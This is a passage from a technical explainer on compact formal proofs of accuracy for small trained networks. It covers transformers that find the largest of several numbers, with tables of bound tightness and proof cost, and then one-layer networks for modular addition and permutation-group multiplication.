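| Multiply out and double the largest entry | 2.0 | v²d | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | vd² | 1.5 |
| Four separate singular values | 43 | vd² | 6 |
| Four separate Frobenius norms | 2,732 | vd | 390 |
| Max row-diff on the last multiplication | 7.94 | vd² | 1.1 |
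| The same, with more pieces removed | 5.67 | vd² | 0.8 |
| Recursive max row-diff | 97 | vd | 14 |

Since there are only 64 tokens, adding 390 to the gap would leave almost nothing to prove. Adding 14 is possible but weakens the bound. Suppose a sequence has largest token 40 and next-largest token 30. The ten steps between them add 12.4 to the attention score, so the head gives 40 roughly 240,000 times as much attention as 30. The recursive bound allows for an error of 97/5.66 ≈ 17, which is more than 12.4. C must therefore allow for 30 drawing about a hundred times as much attention as 40, so it counts the sequence as a mistake. The true leftover error could change the attention ratio by a factor of at most 1.4.

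To turn gaps into accuracy, suppose that C can prove the network right on exactly those sequences whose other tokens are all at least g below the largest. If the largest token is m, it can be in any of four places, and each of the other three places can hold any of m − g + 1 tokens. That makes 4(m − g + 1)³ sequences. Adding these up for every m from g to 63, and writing N for 64 − g, gives N²(N + 1)² sequences, so the provable share is

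N²(N + 1)² / 64⁴

The share is 85% for a gap of 3, 61% for a gap of 8 and 30% for a gap of 17. These figures leave out sequences that contain the largest token more than once, about 3% of the total.

We can compare this with a measured case in which only the treatment of the QK leftover changes. For the hand-studied network, C proves an accuracy of 0.635 when it uses the max row-diff trick on the last QK multiplication, and 0.293 when it uses the recursive version. By the formula, 0.635 corresponds to a gap between 7 and 8, and 0.293 to a gap between 17 and 18, so the recursive version widened the effective gap by about 10 tokens. The estimate in the table implies a widening of 13 tokens, which would have lowered the bound to about 0.22. One likely reason for the difference is that 97 is the figure for the worst of the 64 possible last tokens. C computes a separate bound for each last token,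 and the others are lower.

The estimate is also reasonably accurate for small errors. With the QK table multiplied out in full, the average bound over the 151 networks is 0.702, equivalent to a gap of about 6. Widening that gap by 0.8 tokens gives an estimated bound of 0.66, compared with a measured average of 0.675 for the low-rank QK proof.

#### The direct path has no gap to widen

Errors in the direct path add directly to the logits, so moving the other tokens further below the maximum doesn't offset them. The proof must show that these errors are smaller than the correct logit's lead over the others, which is at least 7 in about 96% of sequences when the head attends fully to the largest token. If the error bound is well below that lead, the proof fails for some sequences, but once the bound exceeds the lead, it fails for nearly all of them at once.

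When C applies the max row-diff trick only to the direct path, the average bound is 0.633, which is 7 percentage points lower than in the sub-cubic proof. When C uses only singular values to bound the direct path, the average bound is 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably the sequences that repeat one token four times, for tokens 7 to 63, because C handles that case separately.

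### How much of the loss comes from noise

So far we have looked at what happens when C treats the leftover weights more or less carefully. To find their share of the total loss, we can follow the average bound over the 151 networks from the longest proof to one of the shortest:

| Proof | Average bound | Points lost at this step | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 | | |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 4.6 | Fewer sequences checked, worst case over positions |
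| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 25.1 | Gaps, separate worst cases for each component |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2.7 | Max row-diff on the last QK multiplication |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 6.5 | Max row-diff on the direct path as well |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 32.7 | Recursive max row-diff on the QK leftover |

The total loss is 71.6 points. Just under 30 of these are lost before C approximates any of the factor matrices. The other 42, nearly three fifths of the total, come from bounding leftover weights.

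The QK leftover accounts for a much smaller share of the loss in a longer proof. The low-rank QK proof loses 32.4 points, and only 2.7 of them, about a twelfth, come from that leftover. The order of the steps also matters a little. If C keeps the direct path multiplied out, changing to the recursive version loses 36 points instead of 33.

In a blog post about the paper, Gross and colleagues describe the problem somewhat differently. They say the fundamental issue is that compressing the weights loses information, and worst-case errors then add up quickly. They estimate that this lowers the bound by about 15% for the direct path and 30 to 40% for the QK circuit. The figures for the hand-studied network are consistent with this: handling the direct path with fewer operations lowers the network's bound from 0.784 to 0.635, and the recursive QK bound then lowers it to 0.293. But these figures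 start from proofs whose bounds had already dropped 25 points in the move from cubic to sub-cubic, and that drop needs another explanation.

#### The drop from cubic to sub-cubic

In the plain sub-cubic proof, C multiplies out all five tables, so it has access to every entry, including the noise. Part of the loss comes from the gaps, which exclude about 6.9% of all sequences in the hand-studied network. If that figure is typical, the remaining loss of about 18 points comes from decoupling, which means that C computes the worst case of each component separately.

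Gross and his team note in the *Compact Proofs* slides that scoring each token for attention and harm together, as the cubic proof does with the same tables, would take too long here. C can't check that many combinations in the time allowed, and a better understanding of the leftover weights wouldn't change that.

The mean+diff trick makes it less clear what counts as noise. When C averages the direct path over the last token, it bounds the remaining variation in the worst case, much as it does with leftover weights. Some of this variation has a visible pattern, though it could also be called noise. The direct path slightly favours the last token itself as the answer, and in the QK table some last tokens direct attention to large numbers more strongly than others do. C ignores these patterns to save computation, which loosens the bound only slightly because the patterns are small.

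Without mean+diff, the sub-cubic bound drops by another 35 points, to 0.349. The recursive treatment of the QK leftover lowers the bound by about as much, but the drop from removing mean+diff occurs even with all the tables known exactly. A steep fall in the bound as proofs get shorter is therefore weak evidence of noise unless one knows which step caused it.

#### Why not multiply everything out

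On this network, the largest loss from noise doesn't even slow the whole proof's growth, because C still has to multiply out the OV table. Filan asked Gross what was wrong with multiplying the matrices, which seems a small task compared with running the network on every input. Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000.

Gross expects trouble when there are nonlinear layers between the matrices, because one can no longer merge the matrices into a single table and has to consider all the ways the nonlinear steps might interact. Filan suggested that this amounts to running the network on every input again, and Gross agreed. So the recursive bound matters mainly for deeper networks, where multiplying everything out in advance won't work.

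### Whether the cancellation has a short explanation

The true leftover stays at 1.85 because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If someone could briefly explain why they cancel, C might be able to check the explanation instead of doing the multiplication. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation that a person could follow for why noise or approximation errors don't build up across a network's layers. They point to results by Hänni and others on error correction in untrained, randomly initialised networks.

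Gross gave Filan a simpler example. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, but confirming this for a particular collection requires comparing the vectors pair by pair. Gross said a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

Gross and colleagues also tested how random the leftover is. They replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values, either by shuffling the real entries or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution, and multiplied the results together. Over 100 samples, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover has some structure.

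The errors are larger when both the last token and the attended token are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, the second largest tends to be further below it, so a little noise does less harm and training does less to reduce it.

This pattern makes the leftover bigger than chance would, so it can't explain why the errors stay small. Its effect is also minor, since the difference between 1.31 and 1.85 changes the gap by less than a tenth of a token, whereas the recursive bound adds 14. The errors cancel even better in the shuffled matrices, so the cancellation doesn't seem to depend on anything the network learned. I think this is the best evidence for the conjecture in these experiments. The entries behave much like random numbers, which is a short explanation of a kind, but it only covers typical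 matrices, and C needs a guarantee for one particular set of weights.

Still, nobody has proved that 97 is the best bound possible for that amount of computation. Gross told Filan that he and his colleagues had found the main structure of these networks, but that subtle details about "coincidences of random numbers" might keep the noise terms from growing more than they do.

The other approach is to change the network. Gross thought that replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part might even improve the network's performance, and in 2025 he was advising projects that fine-tuned networks to suppress this kind of noise. The guarantee would then apply to the altered network. He expected more difficulty with numbers that are noise for one task but needed for another, since they can't be set to zero. For these he suggested derandomisation, replacing an arrangement that works by chance with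 a systematic one whose overlaps are easy to bound. Gross and colleagues listed compounding errors first among the open problems in their conference slides.

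## Comparisons across many trained models and longer inputs

Gross and colleagues developed their proofs on one network, then ran the same computations on 150 others that differ only in random seed. Some of the resulting bounds are much tighter than others. For a given strategy, proof length hardly changes between networks, so the differences in tightness must come from the networks themselves.

### Networks closer to rank one get tighter bounds

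The low-rank proofs replace the QK table with a rank-one matrix, which fits some networks better than others. Gross and colleagues measure the fit by dividing the table's largest singular value by its second largest. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. They plot this ratio against tightness for each way of handling the QK residual.

The trend is clearest for a strategy they call "svd", in which C calculates the rank-one part exactly and allows for an error of √2 times the largest singular value of the rest. The best-fitting straight line through the 151 networks is

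tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

On this line, a network with an average ratio has a tightness of about 0.56, and one with a ratio of 750 has a tightness of about 0.59. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variance in tightness (R² = 0.41).

Gross and colleagues conclude that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound even at a fixed proof length. The data fit this, but part of the link follows from how the proof works. C subtracts the rank-one part, which leaves the table's second singular value as the largest, so a network where that value is small automatically gets a small error allowance. The first singular value varies by only about 5% between networks and the second by about 21%, so a high ratio of the first to the second mostly means that the second is small.

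One can estimate the slope without looking at any bounds. When the ratio rises from 490 to 750, the second singular value falls from about 16 to 10.4, and the error allowance falls from about 22.5 to 14.7. At roughly 7 units of error per token, the required gap between the largest number and the others shrinks by about 1.1 tokens, which raises the accuracy bound by 4 to 5 percentage points. The fitted line gives 5.2 points. The correlation therefore confirms that the leftover lowers the bound in the expected way and by about the expected amount, but it is weak evidence for any broader claim about understanding. A stronger test would shrink the leftover in one network and rerun the proof with everything else unchanged.

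The same arithmetic predicts a curve that flattens, because the error allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/ratio. Doubling the ratio from 300 to 600 narrows the gap by about 2.6 tokens, and doubling it again narrows the gap by only 1.3. Gross and colleagues note that, for networks trained on longer inputs, the upward trend is clearest at the low end.

#### The other 59%

Networks with the same ratio still differ in tightness by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation around the line). The plain sub-cubic proof has a similar spread, 3.3 points, even though it multiplies the QK table out in full and so has no QK leftover to bound. Most of the unexplained variation therefore probably comes from other parts of the network. Seeds differ slightly in how strongly the head copies a token, how steeply attention rises with the token's size, and how large the direct path is. Gross and colleagues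 didn't measure how much each contributes.

The network they studied by hand shows how little the ratio can tell us about a single case. Its ratio is about 500, nearly one standard deviation below average. Yet it does better than average in all four low-rank proofs for which they give its result, by between 1 and 12 points. (Those proofs use the max row-diff trick, for which the trend is less clear than for "svd".)

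There is a further reason to expect weaker trends when C uses less computation. The true leftover error varies a lot between networks, but bounds computed from the separate factor matrices hardly vary at all:

| Measure of the QK leftover | Average over 151 networks | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| True largest difference within a row | 1.99 | 0.68 | 34% |
| Bound from the product's largest singular value | 11.8 | 2.8 | 24% |
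| Bound from four separate singular values | 46.8 | 4.2 | 9% |
| Bound from four separate Frobenius norms | 2,670 | 140 | 5% |

The factor matrices contain about the same amount of noise in every network, but when they are multiplied, the noise cancels more in some networks than in others. A bound that treats each factor separately doesn't account for this cancellation, so it is barely tighter for a network whose leftover errors are unusually small.

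Gross and colleagues also suggest running many strategies on each network and using the best-performing one to learn about that network. For example, suppose the recursive max row-diff bound improves when C first subtracts the average row of each factor. Then the factors still share some structure after C has removed their leading pieces, so the "noise" has some pattern.

### Simpson's paradox in the data

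Comparing different proofs gives the opposite trend. The cubic proof uses little of the interpretation and proves an average accuracy of 0.953, while the quadratic QK proof uses much more and proves 0.316. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when one pools the groups. Here the groups are classes of proof, and the shorter proofs use more of the interpretation but prove lower accuracies.

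The label "Simpson's paradox" is a little loose, because a textbook case uses the same quantity within and across groups, while "understanding" here means two things. Within a class, it means how closely the rank-one pattern matches the network's weights, and across classes, it means how much structure the proof assumes instead of checking. The two trends are compatible because assuming more structure can loosen a bound, while a better match to the assumed structure tightens it.

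Gross and colleagues attribute the trend across classes to lossy compression. A proof that assumes more structure uses a shorter description of the network, which normally leaves more out, however good the compression scheme is. In their blog post, they say that an explanation needs both compression and correspondence (faithfulness to what the network does).

This explanation includes input compression as well as noise in the weights. The 25-point drop from cubic to sub-cubic proofs comes from this compression, because the sub-cubic proofs sort inputs by two facts at a time instead of three.

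Comparing proofs of similar length that use different amounts of knowledge about the network is fairer. When C approximates the QK circuit, the average bound is 0.284 using singular values alone and 0.675 using the better methods. The difference is even larger for the direct path. Gross and colleagues say that the most extensive understanding gives the largest improvement of this kind. However, some of the improvement comes from the max row-diff trick, which is a general matrix inequality and not a discovery about these networks.

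They also offer a less pessimistic reading, in which the loose bounds suggest gaps in the interpretation and should improve as interpretability does. Further study could shorten the description if the leftover weights have a pattern that nobody has found, but not if they have none. The 151 networks can't settle which reading is right, because the trends in the data are what we would expect under either one.

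### Inputs of five, ten and twenty numbers

To test whether the proofs extend to larger problems, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, 151 for each of four settings. Three settings keep the vocabulary at 64 tokens and lengthen the input to 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The fourth has a vocabulary of 128 tokens and inputs of 10 numbers. The table shows average accuracies and bounds, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

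| | 5 numbers | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 10 numbers, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (estimated) | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.995 | 0.9972 |
| Cubic | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.561 | 0.622 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.405 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.390 |
| Low-rank QK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.547 | 0.594 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.595 |
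| Quadratic QK | 0.354 | 0.392 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| FLOPs, brute force | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁸⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2⁹⁶ |
| FLOPs, cubic | 2²⁶ | 2²⁸ | 2²⁹ | 2³¹ |
| FLOPs, sub-cubic | 2²² | 2²³ | 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ |

Brute force is infeasible here. For 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The brute-force counts are probably too high, as with four numbers, where the blog post gives 2⁴⁰ instead of 2⁴⁷, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes at each of the three input lengths with 64 tokens.

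These networks have too many possible inputs to test them all, so Gross and colleagues estimated their true accuracy by importance sampling. They tested a random sample that included some kinds of input more often than they really occur, then reweighted the results to correct for this. The proved bounds don't depend on the estimate, and their tightness hardly does, because the estimated accuracies are so close to 1. Still, for the 20-number networks, we can be certain only that the average accuracy is at least 88.4%, which the proofs establish.

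The cubic bound also varies more across networks as inputs get longer. Its standard deviation rises from 1.1 points for inputs of 5 numbers to 4.0 points for inputs of 20.

### Why the bounds fall so slowly

The bounds hold up surprisingly well. C can count an input as correct only if every smaller number in it passes a check, and a longer input has more numbers that could fail. If 95% of the candidates pass, C can count about 90% of inputs with two free places, but only 40% of inputs with 18.

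We can work out how much better the longer-input networks must be doing. The earlier conversion from gaps to accuracy extends to any input length. If we also count inputs that contain the largest number more than once, the provable share is very close to

((v + 1 − g) / v)ᵏ

where v is the vocabulary size, k the length of the input and g the gap. With four numbers, the sub-cubic bound of 0.702 corresponds to a gap of about 6.4. If the gap stayed at 6.4 for 20 numbers, the bound would be 17%. The measured bound is 56%, so the effective gap must have narrowed.

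The next table shows the gap that would produce each measured bound and the average distance between the two largest numbers in a random input, about v/(k + 1).

| Setting | Average distance between the top two | Gap, cubic | Gap, sub-cubic | Gap, quadratic QK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers | 12.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 17.0 |
| 10 numbers, 128 tokens | 11.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 numbers | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 13.0 |
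| 10 numbers | 5.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 numbers | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

With the weights held fixed, longer inputs would need a wider gap. To keep the same share of attention, a single 40 among nineteen smaller numbers has to be about 1.5 tokens further ahead than a 40 among three. But the gaps shrink as inputs get longer, roughly in line with the distances in the training data, probably because each setting uses newly trained networks. When the top two numbers in a typical input are only 3 apart, the network has to learn to separate close numbers, and a steeper attention pattern makes any given leftover error less important.

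Gross and colleagues don't report how steep the attention is in these networks, so this is a guess. Another possibility is that the proofs work better when the largest number is near the top of the range. The largest number is 56 or more in 93% of 20-number inputs but in 41% of four-number inputs.

As inputs get longer, narrower gaps raise the bound, while extra places lower it. This explains why some of the looser proofs improve at first. Without mean+diff, the sub-cubic bound rises from 0.349 at four numbers to 0.539 at ten, then drops to 0.486 at twenty. The quadratic QK bound rises from 0.316 to 0.392, then drops to 0.322. These proofs start with very wide gaps, so they gain the most when the gaps narrow.

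Doubling the vocabulary at ten numbers lowers the cubic bound from 0.914 to 0.882 and the sub-cubic bound from 0.674 to 0.622. The sub-cubic gap roughly doubles. Oddly, the quadratic QK proof in this setting does worse when C multiplies out the direct path in full (0.350) than when C only bounds it (0.384). Exact values contain at least as much information as bounds on them, so the difference must come from how the two proofs combine their parts, and a looser bound doesn't always mean that a proof has more noise to handle.

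### What the leftover costs on longer inputs

The loss from leftover weights shrinks as inputs get longer. Replacing the full QK multiplication with the recursive bound loses 39 points on inputs of four numbers, 35 on five, 28 on ten and 24 on twenty. With the more careful low-rank QK proof, the loss falls from 2.7 points to 1.4. The step from cubic to sub-cubic, which does not approximate the weights, loses more on longer inputs, with 24 points lost on five numbers and 32 on twenty.

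Approximating the weights also saves less on longer inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the sub-cubic proofs use v²k² operations to go through cases and v²d to multiply out tables. With a width d of 32, going through cases takes more operations than multiplying out tables once inputs have six or more numbers. At twenty numbers, every sub-cubic proof takes about 2²⁴ operations, regardless of how it treats the QK leftover.

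The link between the singular-value ratio and tightness also survives in all four new settings, though the slope is always shallower than the original 0.00020:

| Setting | Slope for "svd" | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers | 0.00015 | 0.37 |
| 10 numbers | 0.000074 | 0.23 |
| 20 numbers | 0.000098 | 0.22 |
| 10 numbers, 128 tokens | 0.000085 | 0.42 |

Noise may still be a problem in larger networks. The QK leftover doesn't depend on the number of inputs. How far the recursive bound overshoots depends on the network's width, which sets the number of terms in each sum, and on its depth, which adds multiplications. All 755 networks have one layer and the same width, so they show how well the proofs work with more inputs, but not how fast the leftover errors build up with width and depth. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and they expect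 the answer to depend largely on whether interpretability can scale.

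## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

The networks that find the largest number have only one nonlinear step, the softmax in the attention head. Language models also contain layers of neurons, and Gross told Filan that nonlinear parts like these seem to be the hardest to compress. Gross took part in two projects that tried compact proofs on networks with a single layer of neurons. In one, the networks add numbers modulo 59, and the proved error bounds are more than ten times the true errors. In the other, the networks multiply permutations, and most of the accuracy bounds are either nearly perfect or zero.

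### The modular addition network

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on this task in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. The networks trained on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and ended up correct on all 3,481.

Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at ½ for every token, so the attention heads average the two numbers' vectors. The result goes to 512 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A final matrix turns the 512 outputs into 59 logits.

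The ReLU step makes a proof long because one can't merge the matrices on either side of it into a single table. Earlier researchers had described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but they confirmed its behaviour by running it on every input. Ignoring constant factors, this takes 3,481 × 512 × 128, or about 228 million operations. Yip and colleagues wanted a check whose length grows only with the number of weights, here roughly 70,000 operations.

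They started from an algorithm that Zhong and others had found in such networks and named "pizza". The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 12, adding one to a moves the point 12/59 of a turn. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The attention heads average the two points:

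(cos ka + cos kb) / 2 = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. The averaged point therefore lies along the angle k(a+b)/2, which is half the required angle. The neurons have to double it so that the final matrix can give each answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

For some pairs (a, b), the factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is close to zero and the circle for frequency k contributes almost nothing, so the network needs several frequencies.

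### Each neuron as a rectangle

Nobody had explained how the neurons double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works on a single frequency, which accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs and more than 98% in their output weights. At that frequency, each neuron has an input phase φ (the angle by which its input wave is shifted) and an output phase of almost exactly 2φ.

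For one frequency, the neurons' joint contribution to the logit for c is then |cos(k(a−b)/2)| times

Σ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is the strength of neuron i. If we sort the neurons by phase, each term is the area of a rectangle. Its width is wᵢ, and its height is the value of a curve at φᵢ. Adding up such rectangles is the schoolbook way to approximate the area under a curve, so the sum should be close to an integral over the whole circle.

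That integral has a simple value. Write s for k(a+b)/2 and substitute x = s + φ. The ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos x is negative, which leaves

∫ cos x · cos(2x + kc − 2s) dx, for x from −π/2 to π/2

Expanding the second cosine gives cos(kc − 2s) times the integral of cos x · cos 2x, minus sin(kc − 2s) times the integral of cos x · sin 2x. The last integral is zero, because its positive and negative halves match. The integral of cos x · cos 2x is 2/3. The total is

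(2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c))

This is the score the network needs. When cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle, but the result is the same because shifting φ by half a turn shifts 2φ by a full turn.

The doubled output phase had looked like a curiosity of the weights. In this account it is what makes the angle double.

### A bound from one pass through the neurons

A proof has to show how far the sum of rectangles can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero and is linear, so one can tabulate it separately. Dropping a factor of ½, the curve that remains is

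h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ)

and its integral is (4/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)), with an average size of 0.85 over all inputs.

The steepest slope of h is 2. Its derivative has the size |sin x · cos y + 2 cos x · sin y|, with x = s + φ and y = kc + 2φ, and this is at most √(sin²x + 4cos²x), which never exceeds 2. So at a distance d from φᵢ, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. For a rectangle of width w centred on φᵢ, the error is at most

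2 · ∫ |u| du = w²/2, for u from −w/2 to w/2

With N equal, centred rectangles, each has width 2π/N, and the total error is at most N · (2π/N)²/2 = 2π²/N. The same calculation works with the actual edges of the network's rectangles, which are neither equal nor centred. The calculation uses only the widths and phases, so a single pass through the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

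Because h repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues could tighten the bound by laying one half of the circle over the other, which makes the rectangles narrower. They then added an allowance for output phases that differ slightly from 2φ. The table shows the results as fractions of the average size of the integral. The two parts of the bound are calculated from Yip and colleagues' absolute figures and don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

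| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part from the rectangles | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Part from the output phases | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, since assuming that the layer outputs nothing would do as well. All four bounds are below 1, so the explanation does compress the layer, but they are 11 to 16 times the true errors. Even the small allowance for the output phases is by itself larger than the true error.

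#### Other random seeds

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matches its main output frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons break this pattern. The 100 networks contain 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 295 of them (82%) the true errors are all below 0.1.

For those 295 pairs, the median bound on the absolute rectangle error is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the naive bound that sets the integral to zero. The median bound is therefore 47% of the naive one, which is consistent with the four frequencies in the table. About 99% of the bounds are smaller than the naive one. However, Yip and colleagues selected the 295 pairs by measuring the true errors, so the median describes cases where the integral was already known to fit.

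#### Not yet a bound on accuracy

These figures concern the output of one layer. An error below 1 doesn't mean that the network's answer is right, because the answer depends on small differences between logits. At frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high is 60/59 of a turn from the correct one, so it scores 0.994 where the correct answer scores 1. The other three frequencies separate the two, so a proof of accuracy would have to combine all four and show that their total error is smaller than the correct answer's remaining lead.

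A proof of the whole network's accuracy would also need terms that the layer bound leaves out, namely the x/2 part of the ReLU, the neurons' biases, and the connection that carries the averaged vectors past the neurons. Yip and colleagues propose writing every matrix as its idealised pattern plus noise, then bounding the noise terms at several proof lengths. They left this for later, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those for the networks that find the largest number.

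### Why the bound is so loose

Yip and colleagues say their bounds are far from the true errors because they don't completely understand the numerical integration. The rectangles overlap in some regions of the circle and leave gaps in others. When a region with overlaps lies next to one with gaps, the surplus and the shortfall partly cancel, but the team knew of no way to calculate this cancellation in few operations.

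This resembles the leftover in the attention circuit, whose terms also cancel in ways that a short proof can't capture. But here we can separate the noise from the method by calculating the slope bound for a network without noise. The gaps between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 average 0.054, which implies about 116 neurons. For 116 equal, perfectly centred rectangles, the bound 2π²/N is 0.17, while the true error would be below 0.001. The curve lies above the top of each rectangle on one side and below it on the other, and these errors nearly cancel, but the slope bound adds their sizes. Overlaying the two half circles reduces the bound to 0.085 at best, which is still more than the true error of the real, irregular network.

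Much of the looseness comes from the inequality, and the rest comes from the irregular layout. For frequency 12, the rectangle part of the bound is 0.46 in absolute terms, about five times what a regular layout would give.

The phases look close to random. The gaps between them have a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as the mean, and points placed independently at random on a circle would have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to the mean. Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform when the mean gap exceeds the standard deviation, which is true of only 54 of the 100 well-behaved networks. This test is only weak evidence of whether the rectangles cover the circle evenly.

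Yet the sum is much more accurate than it would be with random phases. The values of h have a standard deviation of about 0.48, so a sum over 116 independent phases with equal widths would typically miss the integral by 2π × 0.48/√116, or 0.28. The largest error in the trained network at this frequency is about 0.05. Random phases can still be good enough for the task. The blog post *interpreting modular addition in mlps* reports over 95% accuracy with 256 randomly phased neurons and perfect accuracy with 512, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such a network predicts the right sum with probability tending to 1 as its width grows.

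*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the noise of individual neurons cancels in a related network, which has two layers, 512 neurons and no attention, and adds modulo 23. Its neurons also each have a single frequency and an output phase that is twice the input phase φ. Neurons that share a frequency have nearly equal strengths, and the averages of cos(mφ) and sin(mφ) over them are close to zero for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. He and colleagues call this pattern phase symmetry and prove that it cancels the noise, though their theory mostly replaces the ReLU with squaring.

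#### A possible shortcut

Phase symmetry suggests a cheaper way to check the cancellation. The curve h is a sum of simple waves, and the rectangles get its average value exactly right as long as their widths add up to 2π. All the error comes from waves that repeat 2, 4, 6 or more times around the circle. Let Rₘ be the combined size of Σ wᵢ cos(mφᵢ) and Σ wᵢ sin(mφᵢ), that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. Using the standard series for |cos x|, the error is at most

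0.68·R₂ + 0.23·R₄ + 0.05·R₆ + 0.02·R₈ + …

Computing each R takes one pass through the neurons. No R can exceed 2π, and the coefficients shrink quickly, so the terms after the twentieth add at most 0.10 in total. A checker could compute the first twenty terms exactly and allow 0.10 for the rest. For comparison, the rectangle parts of the published bounds are between 0.34 and 0.46 in absolute terms.

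The gain from this would depend on the values of R in the transformer, which Yip and colleagues don't report. If those values are as close to zero as in He and colleagues' network, the 0.10 would make up most of the bound. Twenty passes through the neurons would save little computation compared with trying all 59 possible sums, but larger moduli would still need only twenty.

The cancellation in this layer therefore seems to come, at least in large part, from structure that the proof doesn't use. Nobody has found comparable structure behind the cancellation in the QK leftover.

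### Leftover frequencies that help the network

The other frequencies in each neuron are an obvious candidate for noise, since they account for only a few percent of its input. Yip and colleagues looked at them because the pizza algorithm does not seem to account fully for the logits. If it did, the logits should contain the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. But a formula with this factor explains 86% of the variance in the logits, compared with 98% for the formula without it that Nanda and others had proposed for the "clock" algorithm.

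The second-largest frequency in a neuron is usually twice its main one, and this holds for about 84% of neurons across the random seeds. Its input phase is also twice the main phase, plus half a turn. Putting these values into the integral gives an extra contribution of

−(π/2) · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When cos(k(a−b)/2) is close to zero, the main frequency gives almost no signal. But cos(k(a−b)) is then close to −1, which makes the extra term positive, so it favours the correct answer. The small second frequency therefore makes the network more reliable.

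A proof that treated everything outside the main frequency as residual noise would have assumed the worst case for this term. Yip and colleagues found that the third-largest frequency follows a similar rule in one case, where it is three times the main frequency. They found no pattern in the fourth.

Researchers still disagree on whether clock and pizza are separate algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites work in which transformers and simpler networks all converge on one divide-and-conquer algorithm. No one has used these accounts to derive competing bounds on accuracy, but researchers have done so for a closely related task.

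### Rival explanations of group multiplication

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. The 120 permutations form the symmetric group S5, where the product of two permutations is the result of carrying out one after the other. A network trained on this group takes two permutations, x and y, and has to output their product xy, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on 40% of these pairs. Each network has one layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies ReLU. For each possible answer z, it then multiplies the result by a number that depends on z and adds the product to the logit for z.

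Two groups of researchers had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and others noticed that the weights follow representations of the group. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that multiplying two matrices matches combining their permutations, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training almost surely leads to this. In Chughtai and others' explanation, the network multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of each answer, but they didn't explain how the ReLUs do the multiplication.

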